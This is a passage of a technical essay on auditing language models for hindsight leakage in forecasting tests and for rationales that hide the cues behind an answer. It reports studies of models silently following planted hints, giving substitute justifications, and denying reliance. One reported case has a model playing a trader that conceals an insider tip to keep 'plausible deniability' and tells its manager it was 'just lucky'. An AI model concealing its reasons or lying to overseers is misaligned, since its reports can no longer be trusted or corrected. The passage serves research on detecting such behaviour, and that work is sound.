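Zhang and Stadie also treat the shrinking gaps as evidence that the documented cutoffs were correct. This is weak evidence, because if GPT-5.5's training text had run to February 2026, the shorter test would have left out the memorised outcomes and the gap would have shrunk anyway. Still, cutoffs later than documented are unlikely to explain all four gaps. The experiment also doesn't separate stale knowledge from changes in the questions over time, but either one is enough to refute the missing premise.

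### No gap despite likely exposure

The opposite error is to conclude that nothing leaked into a model because its scores do not fall after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. The eight models they tested had probably been trained on the earlier papers, but their accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after the cutoff.

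They then blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of these papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time accuracy was slightly lower after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On another set of papers, three older models showed larger drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points. Rewriting the material had apparently made it harder for the models to use what they had memorised. The wording of the questions can therefore affect whether a gap appears, even with the same source material.

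### Why more questions do not settle it

Zhang and Stadie prove that the problem is not a shortage of data. Let $\bar m$ be the model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff. Let $\bar m_0$ be its honest score, meaning the average it would have got on the same questions using only legitimate information. The inflation, or the amount by which leakage improved the score, is

$$B = \bar m_0 - \bar m$$

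The theorem assumes that leakage does not worsen the average score before the cutoff and has no effect after it. It makes no assumption about how honest performance changes over time. Forecasts and outcomes alone then establish only that

$$0 \le B \le 1 - \bar m$$

and every value in this range is consistent with the data.

Suppose a model averages 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on questions from after it. These scores don't determine how much leaked, because nobody observes how the model would have scored on the earlier questions without its memory. That score could have been 0.12, in which case nothing leaked, or anything up to 1, so the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88. The standard argument puts the leakage at 0.06 by assuming the score would have been 0.18. Scoring a million more questions would measure the 0.12 more precisely, but it would not reveal the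 score without memory.

The upper end of this range is far-fetched because it assumes that, without leakage, the model would have been certain and wrong on every question. If the model without leakage would do no worse than always answering 50%, the upper limit falls to 0.13. If it would also do at least as well before the cutoff as after it, the upper limit is the observed gap of 0.06. This second assumption fits Zhang and Stadie's explanation of the gap, but it could fail if the earlier questions were harder. The before-and-after gap may therefore be useful as an upper limit on leakage. Neither assumption raises the lower limit above zero, so the scores still can't show that anything leaked.

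### How much a partial memory helps

A model need not recall an outcome fully to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe partial memory as a mixture of the honest forecast $P_0$ and the actual outcome:

$$P = (1-w)P_0 + wY$$

Here $w$ is 0 if memory has no effect and 1 if the model simply repeats the outcome. The remaining error is $(1-w)(P_0-Y)$. Squaring it and subtracting the result from the honest Brier score gives the improvement:

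$$(P_0-Y)^2 - (1-w)^2(P_0-Y)^2 = w(2-w)(P_0-Y)^2$$

Suppose the forecast without leaked information is 0.6 and the event happens, so the forecast scores 0.16. If memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the score falls to 0.04. This improvement of 0.12 is 75% of the 0.16 that perfect recall would have gained. Moving the forecast only 30% of the way, to 0.72, still achieves 51% of the full gain.

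The formula also implies that leakage improves the score most when the outcome was a surprise. If the honest forecast was 0.1 and the event happened, moving the forecast halfway to 1 improves the score by about 0.61. If the honest forecast was 0.9, the same move improves the score by less than 0.01. An estimate of the share of outcomes a model has memorised is therefore a poor guide to the effect on its score.

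All this assumes that memory only makes forecasts more accurate. A model that recalls a false report or confuses two events would forecast worse because of its memory.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

To measure leakage, an auditor needs information from outside the backtest, such as the date of the training cutoff. Knowledge goes stale gradually, but memorised outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff. If the average Brier score is 0.14 just before the cutoff and 0.17 just after it, the jump of 0.03 is the estimated leakage at that date. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

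The method assumes that performance without leaked information would not jump at the cutoff, which could be false if the mix of questions changed at the same time. It also needs the correct cutoff date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that a model's effective cutoff often differs greatly from the reported one and varies between sources within the same training data. Estimates from a model's behaviour can help check the date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests how well models answer questions about events from different dates, and found that Grok-4's answers stayed good until late 2024, then got worse as it refused more often.

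Even with the right cutoff date, the jump in scores can be too small. People have had little time to write online about outcomes from the last weeks before the cutoff, so the model may barely have memorised them. Some outcomes from just after the cutoff were also nearly certain before it, such as an election in which one candidate had a decisive lead in the polls. Both effects make the scores before and after the cutoff more alike, so a missing jump does not rule out leakage of older outcomes.

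The jump also measures leakage only for questions near the cutoff. Estimating leakage over the whole backtest requires taking the trend in performance without leakage from the period after the cutoff and extending it backwards. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172 depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used.

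### Comparing with a clean model

Another source of outside information is a control model that cannot have memorised the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's average Brier score rises from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the control's rises from 0.20 to 0.24 on the same questions. The control's increase of 0.04 estimates the effect of time, so the remaining 0.02 of the audited model's 0.06 increase is attributed to leakage. Adding that 0.02 to the audited model's score before the cutoff gives a corrected score of 0.14. This method, known as difference-in-differences, can estimate leakage over the whole backtest.

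The control may be a worse forecaster overall, but time has to affect both models equally. This is hard to achieve because a model that has memorised none of the outcomes usually has an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge may be out of date while the audited model's is still current.

A control that is too weak to benefit from fresh knowledge makes leakage look larger. Zhang and Stadie estimated leakage of 0.020 for Qwen3.5 with GPT-5 as the control, and 0.055 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data ended in 2021. Neither estimate was statistically significant. A control that benefits too much from fresh knowledge can hide real leakage.

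An auditor can partly test the assumption by checking whether the two models' scores move in parallel on questions that neither could have memorised. The scores of GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 did not. The mismatch would overstate leakage, so if it also held around the date the researchers tested, it cannot explain why they found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5.

### Asking the same question in different words

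An auditor without a usable cutoff or control can ask the model each question in several wordings and average the answers to reduce the noise due to wording. The auditor then checks whether the average forecast, $P$, is related to its error, $Y-P$.

For a well-calibrated honest forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, there should be no such relation. A model with partial memory has moved towards the truth but not far enough, so its high forecasts tend to be too low and its low forecasts too high. If $w$ is the same for every question and the honest forecast equals the crowd's forecast $c$, the covariance between forecast and error is

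$$w(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]$$

The statistic is positive for partial memory but zero when $w$ is either 0 or 1. A model that has memorised every outcome perfectly has no remaining error, so the statistic is zero, just as it is for a model that has memorised nothing. It can therefore detect partial leakage but cannot measure how much leaked.

The probe also fails when models are overconfident, because their high forecasts tend to be too high, which hides the pattern. Auditors have to correct for this using questions that cannot have leaked. Zhang and Stadie tested the probe on real forecasts by Qwen3.5 and found a significant signal of 0.0100 with one standard correction, but an insignificant 0.0058 with another. The probe therefore failed a stability requirement they had set in advance.

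### Planting a leak

To test these methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on about 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions settled before a pretend cutoff of April 2026. The documents used to train one model stated the outcomes, while the researchers removed the outcomes from those used to train the other. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions to have its document appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times in the training text.

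Comparing the two models question by question gives the true effect of the leak. Questions without documents showed no significant effect. A single document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063. With 64 copies, the improvement grew from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This broadly fits the partial-memory formula, although the formula predicted a larger improvement on the hardest questions.

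| What an auditor would measure | Model with leaked outcomes | Model without them |
|---|---|---|
| before-and-after gap | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| jump within 90 days of the cutoff | 0.052 | 0.012 |

The jump correctly revealed the leak, and a test at a false cutoff 120 days earlier found nothing significant. But the true average improvement on the questions with planted documents was only 0.024, less than half the jump. One reason for the difference is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to favour "no" on every question. This did little harm before the cutoff, when few events happened, but it worsened the model's scores after the cutoff by 0.028, which made the jump larger.

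The experiment also does not show that the jump method works when fresh knowledge produces a misleading before-and-after gap, because no such gap appeared here. The simple before-and-after gap was almost the same as the jump estimate for the model with leaked outcomes, and it was closer to zero than the jump estimate for the clean model.

It also covers only one base model and a light form of additional training. For evidence from full-scale training, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch on data containing known numbers of copies of test questions. Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but the questions had no dates, so Zhang and Stadie could not use them to test the effect of time.

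### Results for leading models

Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with two that had later cutoffs and found no significant jump at any of the four documented cutoffs. The test could reliably detect only jumps larger than 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed leakage as large as the 0.024 in the planted experiment.

They also used GPT-5 as a control for five models whose raw gaps ranged from 0.006 to 0.060, only one of which was significant. None of the corrected estimates was significantly above zero, and two were significantly below it, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a good match for those two models. The test also split the questions at July 2025. That date probably falls within Qwen3.5's training period, so the test would have missed leakage that was equally large before and after it.

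The only positive finding on forecasting is for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so these cannot contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over such forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

This is reasonable evidence of leakage, but the size is uncertain. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. Tests at dates with no cutoff gave jumps of up to 0.048, some statistically significant. The researchers also ran a similar comparison on DeepSeek-V3.1, which could not have memorised outcomes from December 2025. The jump was 0.031, but the interval, from −0.019 to 0.328, was too wide to rule out an artefact as large as the GPT-5.5 result.

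The method gave clearer results on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming-contest problems that earlier work had found to be contaminated. GPT-4o's success rate showed a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's showed a jump of 9.5 points at its own. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other models' cutoffs. GPT-4o's result held up when the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty, but Claude's became marginal.

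### What a recall question adds

The theorem covers only forecasts and outcomes, so it does not directly apply to a test that uses Lookahead Propensity (LAP), which comes from a separate recall question. But the test by Gao and colleagues gives only the sign of the bias, and the partial-memory formula helps explain why.

Since the outcome $Y$ is $\mu + \varepsilon$, their contaminated forecast $\mu + \gamma L\varepsilon$ equals $(1-\gamma L)\mu + \gamma L Y$, which is Zhang and Stadie's mixture with $w = \gamma L$. LAP estimates $L$, the amount of memory, but not $\gamma$, how much the forecast relies on it. If $L$ is 0.8, $w$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and the model may have gained between 0% and 96% of the benefit of perfect recall.

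A low LAP could still narrow the range of possible honest scores considerably. Since $\gamma$ is at most 1, $w$ cannot exceed $L$. If $L$ is 0.1 for every question and the observed Brier score is 0.20, the honest score is at most $0.20/0.9^2$, or about 0.25. This bound assumes that LAP captures everything the model could recall while forecasting, which it may not.

The two theories also conflict over which outcomes models recall. Gao and colleagues' proof assumes that LAP is unrelated to how surprising the outcome was. But models recall dramatic events best, and many of those are surprises. Zhang and Stadie's formula gives memory the largest effect for surprising outcomes.

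Zhang and Stadie suggest a more modest use for recall questions, to check that a supposedly clean control model has not memorised the outcomes. The claim-level audits by Zhang and colleagues also use outside information, the dates of facts in a rationale, but they can count only the recalled facts that appear in the model's written output.

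## When a language model uses a cue and does not say so

Forecast scores alone can't establish how much a language model relied on hindsight, so an auditor may read the model's rationale or ask the model. This works when the rationale mentions the cue, as when a model listed Elon Musk's $20 million fine among its reasons. A rationale that omits the cue is much harder to interpret.

### Silence, substitution, denial and lying

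Suppose a hospital tests a diagnosis aid on old cases. One patient arrived short of breath, the doctors treated her for pneumonia, and she died. The autopsy found a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and somebody left that result in the file. When the hospital asks what the doctors should have suspected at admission, the aid answers "pulmonary embolism". Without the autopsy result it always answers "pneumonia", so the first answer relied on the autopsy. The aid could mislead a reviewer about this in several ways.

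| Behaviour | What the aid does |
|---|---|
| silence | cites her breathlessness and fast pulse and does not mention the autopsy |
| substitute justification | says that a recent long flight decided the matter, although deleting the flight from the file does not change the answer |
| denial | answers "no" when a reviewer asks whether the autopsy affected the diagnosis |
| lie | answers "no" although it knows that the autopsy affected the diagnosis |

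A silent rationale may consist entirely of true statements about the patient. The substitute justification gives a false reason for the aid's answer, and the denial is false about the autopsy's role in it. A reviewer can detect any of the three by changing the file and comparing the aid's answers with what it wrote.

The reviewer also needs evidence of what the aid knew before calling the denial a lie. Good evidence would be a passage, in reasoning the reviewer was not meant to see, where the aid wrote that the autopsy settled the diagnosis and that it should not admit this. Without such evidence, the "no" may be a mistake about how the aid reached its answer.

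None of these labels fits if the aid would have answered "pulmonary embolism" without the autopsy, because leaving the autopsy out of its explanation would then hide nothing about the answer.

### The hint experiment

Researchers usually study silence by planting a cue themselves, since they then know exactly what it was and can remove it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
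2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Read the rationale in each of those cases and decide whether it admits the hint's influence.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of these cases in which the model's rationale admits use of the cue. The third step is necessary because a rationale need not mention a cue that had no effect on the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. On new questions with a different correct answer, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned the position of the answer, which was appropriate given how rarely they chose B.

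Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers but did not appear in their chains of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.

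In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training led a model to exploit hints for a higher reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

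### Twelve open models

*Lie to Me* (March 2026) is a much broader test, covering 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Young asked each model 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs.

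In 10,276 cases, a hint written into the prompt changed the model's answer to the hinted option. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning text showed that the answer depended on the hint. Each model has equal weight in the table.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| the model chose this option in an earlier conversation (consistency) | 34.2% |
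| a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 57.2% |
| tags around the question list this as the answer | 70.4% |
| someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key (unethical) | 72.9% |
| the automatic grader expects this option (grader) | 73.8% |

The sixth hint only moved the target option to the top of the list. Young left it out of this comparison because it added no text for a rationale to mention and it changed few answers.

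When every type of hint counted equally, average acknowledgement ranged from 39.8% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When every case counted equally, the range was 39.7% to 89.9% for the same two models. The DeepSeek model's second score is higher because most of its changed answers must have come from grader and unethical hints, which it acknowledged more than 90% of the time. The first measure is therefore fairer for comparing models. Model size, measured by the number of parameters active at a time, explained only 7% of the variation between models.

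Young expected models to acknowledge grader hints less often than appeals to authority, but they acknowledged them more often. He suggests that safety training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, and that acknowledging deference to an expert conflicts with training to reason independently. The wording of the hints may also have contributed, since the unethical hint included an instruction to use the stolen answer, while the consistency hint included a reminder to "reason independently".

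These rates come from the reasoning text, which users of a diagnosis aid might never see. A rougher keyword count found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. Young, who also wrote *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) about this gap, describes it as systematic suppression. That seems too strong, because every model was instructed to give its final answer as a single letter, which leaves no room to mention the hint or any other reason.

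### Medical questions and leading models

Afolabi and colleagues ran a version of the experiment closer to the diagnosis aid, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." to 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the hint was wrong, accuracy fell by 65 percentage points for ChatGPT-5, 69 for Claude 4.1 Opus and 74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, though mentioning the hint did not make Claude much less likely to follow it.

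Claude's 51% covers all the questions with wrong hints, including those where Claude kept its original answer, so it is not quite an acknowledgement rate. Some of the mentions may come from explanations that rejected the hint. A program found the mentions by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones.

In the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it no longer had a viable test of this kind because recent models rarely showed the behaviour the test relied on. But newer Claude models, including Fable 5, still switch to wrong hinted answers, though less often than the models in Anthropic's 2025 study. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models switch relatively often and rarely mention the hint. Outsiders can read only a summary of these newer models' reasoning, so some summaries may have left out a mention of the hint that was in the full text.

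### What models answer when someone asks

A model that doesn't mention a cue in its rationale might still acknowledge using it if asked directly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by planting the cue in the model's own reasoning. They used 50 requests for lists in which one item nearly always appeared, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

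The researchers then started the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave that item out. The sentence gave either a hateful reason ("I HATE HUMAN") or a mild one, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. The item's frequency fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. When the researchers asked why the model had not mentioned the item, the reply sometimes gave the planted reason as the model's own. The table shows how often this happened.

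| Model | Hateful reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Most of the other replies gave a different reason instead, for example that the list was meant to cover diverse fields. Nobody had asked about the planted sentence, so these replies were not strictly denials.

The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because the researchers asked the model the question after every run with a planted sentence, including the 44% of mild-reason runs in which it had kept the item. If none of those replies counted as disclosure, the rate among mild-reason runs that omitted the item would be about 63%. The difference between hateful and mild reasons is more informative. Qwen3-235B disclosed mild reasons four times as often as hateful ones, so its low rate for hateful reasons can't be due to a general inability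 to report what its reasoning contained.

William Walden's 2026 study examines cases in which models explicitly deny using a hint when asked. If the hint changed the answer, the denial is false, but whether it is also a lie depends on what information the model had about its use of the hint.

### The trader with an insider tip

The clearest evidence of knowledge comes from a different kind of experiment, in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play Alpha, an automated trader at a fictional company called WhiteStone. Alpha received a tip about an unannounced merger and knew that management would not approve of trading on it. It often traded anyway, then gave its manager another reason for the trade. When the manager asked whether it had known about the merger in advance, it often said no.

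*When Agents Collude* (2026) includes an example from the same scenario with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. In its private reasoning, the model recommended buying the shares before the news broke. It then planned to leave the tip out of its report "to maintain plausible deniability" and to present the trade as the result of additional analysis. When the manager asked about foreknowledge, it replied, "we were just lucky". This goes beyond silence and substitution, because the model had written down both the truth and its plan to hide it. A single transcript from an invented setting is evidence that such behaviour can happen, but not of how often it does.

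The manager asked whether Alpha had the information, not whether it had influenced the trade, and the model could answer that question by checking its messages. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reconstructs the scenario and gives Alpha the tip in every version, so admitting to having it is always truthful, even when the trading log records that Alpha did not trade. The reconstruction also varies whether the manager already knows about the tip. This helps test for intent, because a model that denies having the tip to keep the manager ignorant has less reason to do so when the manager already knows.

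A reviewer of the diagnosis aid could similarly ask whether the file contained an autopsy result. The reviewer would learn more from a false "no" to this question than from a false "no" about whether the autopsy influenced the diagnosis, though the aid could still have overlooked the result.

### Whether a silent rationale is an unfaithful one

Specialists call a rationale faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Many treat a rationale as unfaithful if the model switched to the answer a hint suggested and the rationale does not acknowledge the hint. That judgment is correct only if the hint caused the switch, the judge read the rationale correctly, and an accurate account would have had to include the hint.

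Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so an answer can move to the hinted option by chance. Young ran each question once with each hint and did not correct for this. About 3% of answers (186 of 5,976) moved to the target with the hint that only reordered the options, which gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. If chance moves were as common with the consistency hint, they would account for 186 of its 650 changed answers. An accurate rationale would not cite the hint for those answers, and excluding them would raise the hint's acknowledgement rate, counting every case equally, from 35.5% to about 50%. The same correction would raise the rate for the unethical hint only from 79.4% to about 84%. The correction may be too large, because moving an option to the top can itself attract answers.

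Asking each question many times shows whether a hint matters on average, but that may not be enough to classify any one rationale. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked each question 100 times with and without a hint, and kept questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common. But if a hint raises an answer's frequency from 30% to 40%, about three-quarters of the rationales that reach that answer would probably have done so without the hint.

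Judges also disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. Young scored the same 10,276 cases with a second method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent the remaining rationales to a panel of three language models. The overall acknowledgement rate was 82.6% with this method and 69.7% with Claude. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. Nearly all the professor-hint rationales that Claude counted as failures passed the second method, mostly because they mentioned the professor. Claude failed them because it did not judge that the answer depended on the professor's opinion.

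Young's results contradict his claim that the models' rankings stay stable across the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the phrase search and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks ninth under the phrase search and third under Claude. Young argues in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), that acknowledgement rates are not an objective property of a model.

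Studies differ on how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges using a hint. Anthropic's study reported 39% and Young reported 74.8%. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reported 59% for a hint attributed to a professor. Young attributes his higher figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

### Small nudges and missing self-knowledge

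The remaining assumption is that an accurate rationale would mention the hint. This is most plausible when the model reads the hint and adopts its answer outright. Macar and colleagues, however, studied 40 rationales that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They made the model continue from different points in its reasoning and found that the hint's influence usually built up gradually. The hint seemed to affect many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

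The autopsy result might make the diagnosis aid recall more facts about clots and stop reasoning sooner when the argument pointed to a clot. Every sentence in the rationale could then be a real step towards the diagnosis, and none would naturally mention the autopsy. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that statements in a chain of thought usually serve a purpose, and that mentioning a hint may not help the model reach its answer.

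Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers confuse incomplete rationales with unfaithful ones. A model computes many things in parallel, so any written account leaves something out. They gave three small models several kinds of hint, and the usual test classified at least 80% of the rationales as unfaithful. They then sampled many rationales for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, this chance reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in tags or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

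The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks. If each rationale had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

So the result is compatible with a model that leaves the hint out of most of its rationales, and a doctor normally reads only one. The 2026 version of the paper draws the more modest conclusion that omitting the hint does not by itself prove a rationale unfaithful. That is right, but whether the rationale is unfaithful or merely incomplete matters less to the hospital, because in either case the doctor who reads it does not learn about the autopsy.

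Denials are also hard to interpret because a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. When a reviewer asks the diagnosis aid whether the autopsy mattered, it writes new text based on the conversation so far. That conversation contains the autopsy result and the diagnosis, but not the diagnosis the aid would have given without the autopsy. The aid's answer could therefore be wrong but sincere, insofar as a model can be sincere. An admission may likewise be a plausible guess. A false denial is harder to excuse when the reasoning text says that the hint decided the answer and the model can still see that text, because the model then only has to repeat what it wrote.

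### Cues that take reasoning to use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a more hopeful argument in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer and checked whether an automated monitor could tell from the chain of thought that a model had used one. METR reported that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always gave the monitor enough information to detect that it had used one.

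If a hint says "the answer is B", a language model can adopt it without writing anything about it. If the hint is a calculation that leads to B, a model that can't do the calculation internally has to write down the steps to use the hint.

Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern across 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. He also separates how often a model follows a cue from how often it conceals a cue that it followed, since a low rate of silent use could mean either that the model rarely follows the cue or that it rarely conceals doing so. In one example he quotes, Claude Opus 4.8 first works out that the answer should be A and then writes, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify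 D." A reader who saw only the resulting case for D would not know that the model had first reached a different answer.

METR's argument is reassuring about complicated cues but not about the simplest ones, which include many hindsight cues. The aid can use "Autopsy: pulmonary embolism" without any reasoning, but it might need several steps to interpret a list of organ weights and tissue findings, and it would be more likely to write those steps down.

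### How closely planted hints resemble hindsight cues

A planted hint and an autopsy result both give the answer in a few words, and a model can use either without writing out any reasoning. They differ in other ways, and those differences do not all support the same conclusion.

Unlike most planted hints, hindsight cues are usually right. This probably makes them harder to spot in a rationale, because a model can more easily find good arguments for a correct answer. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Some of the helpful hints may not have affected its answers, since it could have solved those puzzles anyway.

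Correct hints are hard to study for the same reason. Afolabi and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy with correct hints and interpret this as strong sensitivity to the hints. But without hints, ChatGPT already answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, Gemini 89 and Claude 86. Only the other 8 to 14 questions could show a model changing its answer to match a correct hint.

Real cues can also be easier to acknowledge. Unlike a professor's opinion, which is outside the facts of the question, an autopsy is medical evidence. A model has no obvious reason to leave it out unless told to use only what was known at admission. The forecasting models that Zhang and colleagues audited often wrote later events into their rationales as ordinary facts. But an instruction to ignore everything after admission might, like TEMPO's training, stop the aid from mentioning the autopsy but not from using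 it.

With other hindsight cues, a rationale has nothing specific to mention. If a doctor who knew the diagnosis from the autopsy wrote the case summary and put the long flight in the first line, the aid can cite the flight accurately without detecting that the autopsy is why it was placed there. A remembered outcome is just as hard to detect, because a model that recalls Kodak's surge can explain a forecast of "up" by citing only the headline.

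## Tests for reliance that the model does not admit

The tests for ordinary models do not require an explanation from the model, so an auditor can still use several of them when a model's rationale does not mention the information it should not use.

An auditor of the diagnosis aid can read old files to look for autopsy results and late notes, but this won't show what the model learned in training. A surprisingly high score is still a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show how much information leaked.

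To adapt field blanking, the auditor gives the model a prompt pair, the same file with and without the cue, and compares the answers. To adapt field shuffling, the auditor swaps one cue for another. These are the most useful tests to carry over, but like the originals, they can fail when the same information appears elsewhere in the file. For example, deleting the autopsy result achieves little if a later letter mentions the clot that the pathologist found.

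Retraining a large model without the field would mean training it again on text that leaves out the outcomes. Only the developer could do that, and it would be very expensive, so this test is mostly limited to the small models trained on text up to a given date.

A silent live trial still works, and it rules out hindsight from both documents and memory because the new patients' outcomes don't exist yet. If the aid finds 80% of lung clots in old files but only 50% in live ones, hindsight is a likely explanation. But the trial doesn't show which cue the aid used, and the hospital has to wait for the final diagnoses.

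### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital has files on 1,000 patients who died, each with one line giving the autopsy result. The auditor runs the diagnostic aid on three versions of every file: one without the autopsy line, one with it, and one with a neutral phrase in its place, such as "Records office: file complete". The auditor then counts how often the answer changed from a different diagnosis without the line to the one the autopsy found.

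| Version | Answers that moved to the autopsy's diagnosis | Of these, rationales that mention the autopsy |
|---|---|---|
| with the autopsy line | 240 | 90 |
| with the neutral phrase | 40 | none |

Forty answers changed in the test with the neutral phrase, even though that phrase contains no medical information. Any edit can change a close decision, and a model may change its answer with no edit at all. About 40 of the 240 changes would therefore have happened anyway, which leaves about 200 attributable to the autopsy line. The margin of sampling error is roughly 30 either way.

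The rationales don't mention the autopsy in 150 of the 240 cases, but the auditor can't tell which 40 answers changed by chance. If all 40 are among those 150 cases, the autopsy changed 110 answers without being mentioned, and the acknowledgement rate is 45% (90 of 200). If all 40 are among the cases that mention it, the autopsy changed all 150 answers without being mentioned, and the rate is 25% (50 of 200). The true values are probably nearer 110 and 45%, because a rationale is less likely to mention the autopsy when the answer changed by chance. Without the control phrase, the auditor would have reported a rate of 37.5% (90 of 240) and not known the range.

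The choice of control determines what the audit measures. The line "Autopsy: result withheld" contains no diagnosis, but it shows that the patient died. If that line changed 100 answers, about 60 of the 200 would be due to news of the death and 140 to the diagnosis.

A simple pair also misses reliance when the aid would have given the autopsy's diagnosis anyway, because its answer is the same with or without the autopsy line. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer test with two cues that point to different answers, and counts a model as influenced if its answer follows the cue both times. The hospital's auditor could write a second version of each file with a false autopsy result. An aid that answers "pulmonary embolism" with the real line and "heart attack" with the false one is relying on the line, even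 if it would have answered "pulmonary embolism" without it. However, the false result may contradict the rest of the file, and an aid that doesn't follow it for that reason might still rely on a true one.

Running each version once gives a fair estimate of the total but says little about any one patient. For that, the auditor has to run each version many times. If the diagnosis appears in a share $q$ of the runs with the control phrase and a share $p$ of the runs with the cue, and the cue never makes that diagnosis less likely, the share of the cued answers attributable to the cue is

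$$\frac{p-q}{p}$$

If the model names the clot in 5% of a patient's runs without the autopsy and 95% with it, the autopsy accounts for about 95% of the answers that name the clot in the runs that include it. If the rates are 40% and 50%, it accounts for only 20%. Small effects also take many runs to detect. With 100 runs of each version, a rise from 40% to 50% is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be noise.

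Auditors can reduce this noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, as Young did in the study of 12 open models. But *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that some hosted models may vary even then. Auditors would still need the control phrase with a perfectly repeatable model, because an irrelevant edit can change a close decision at any temperature.

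### Why reading the claims is not enough

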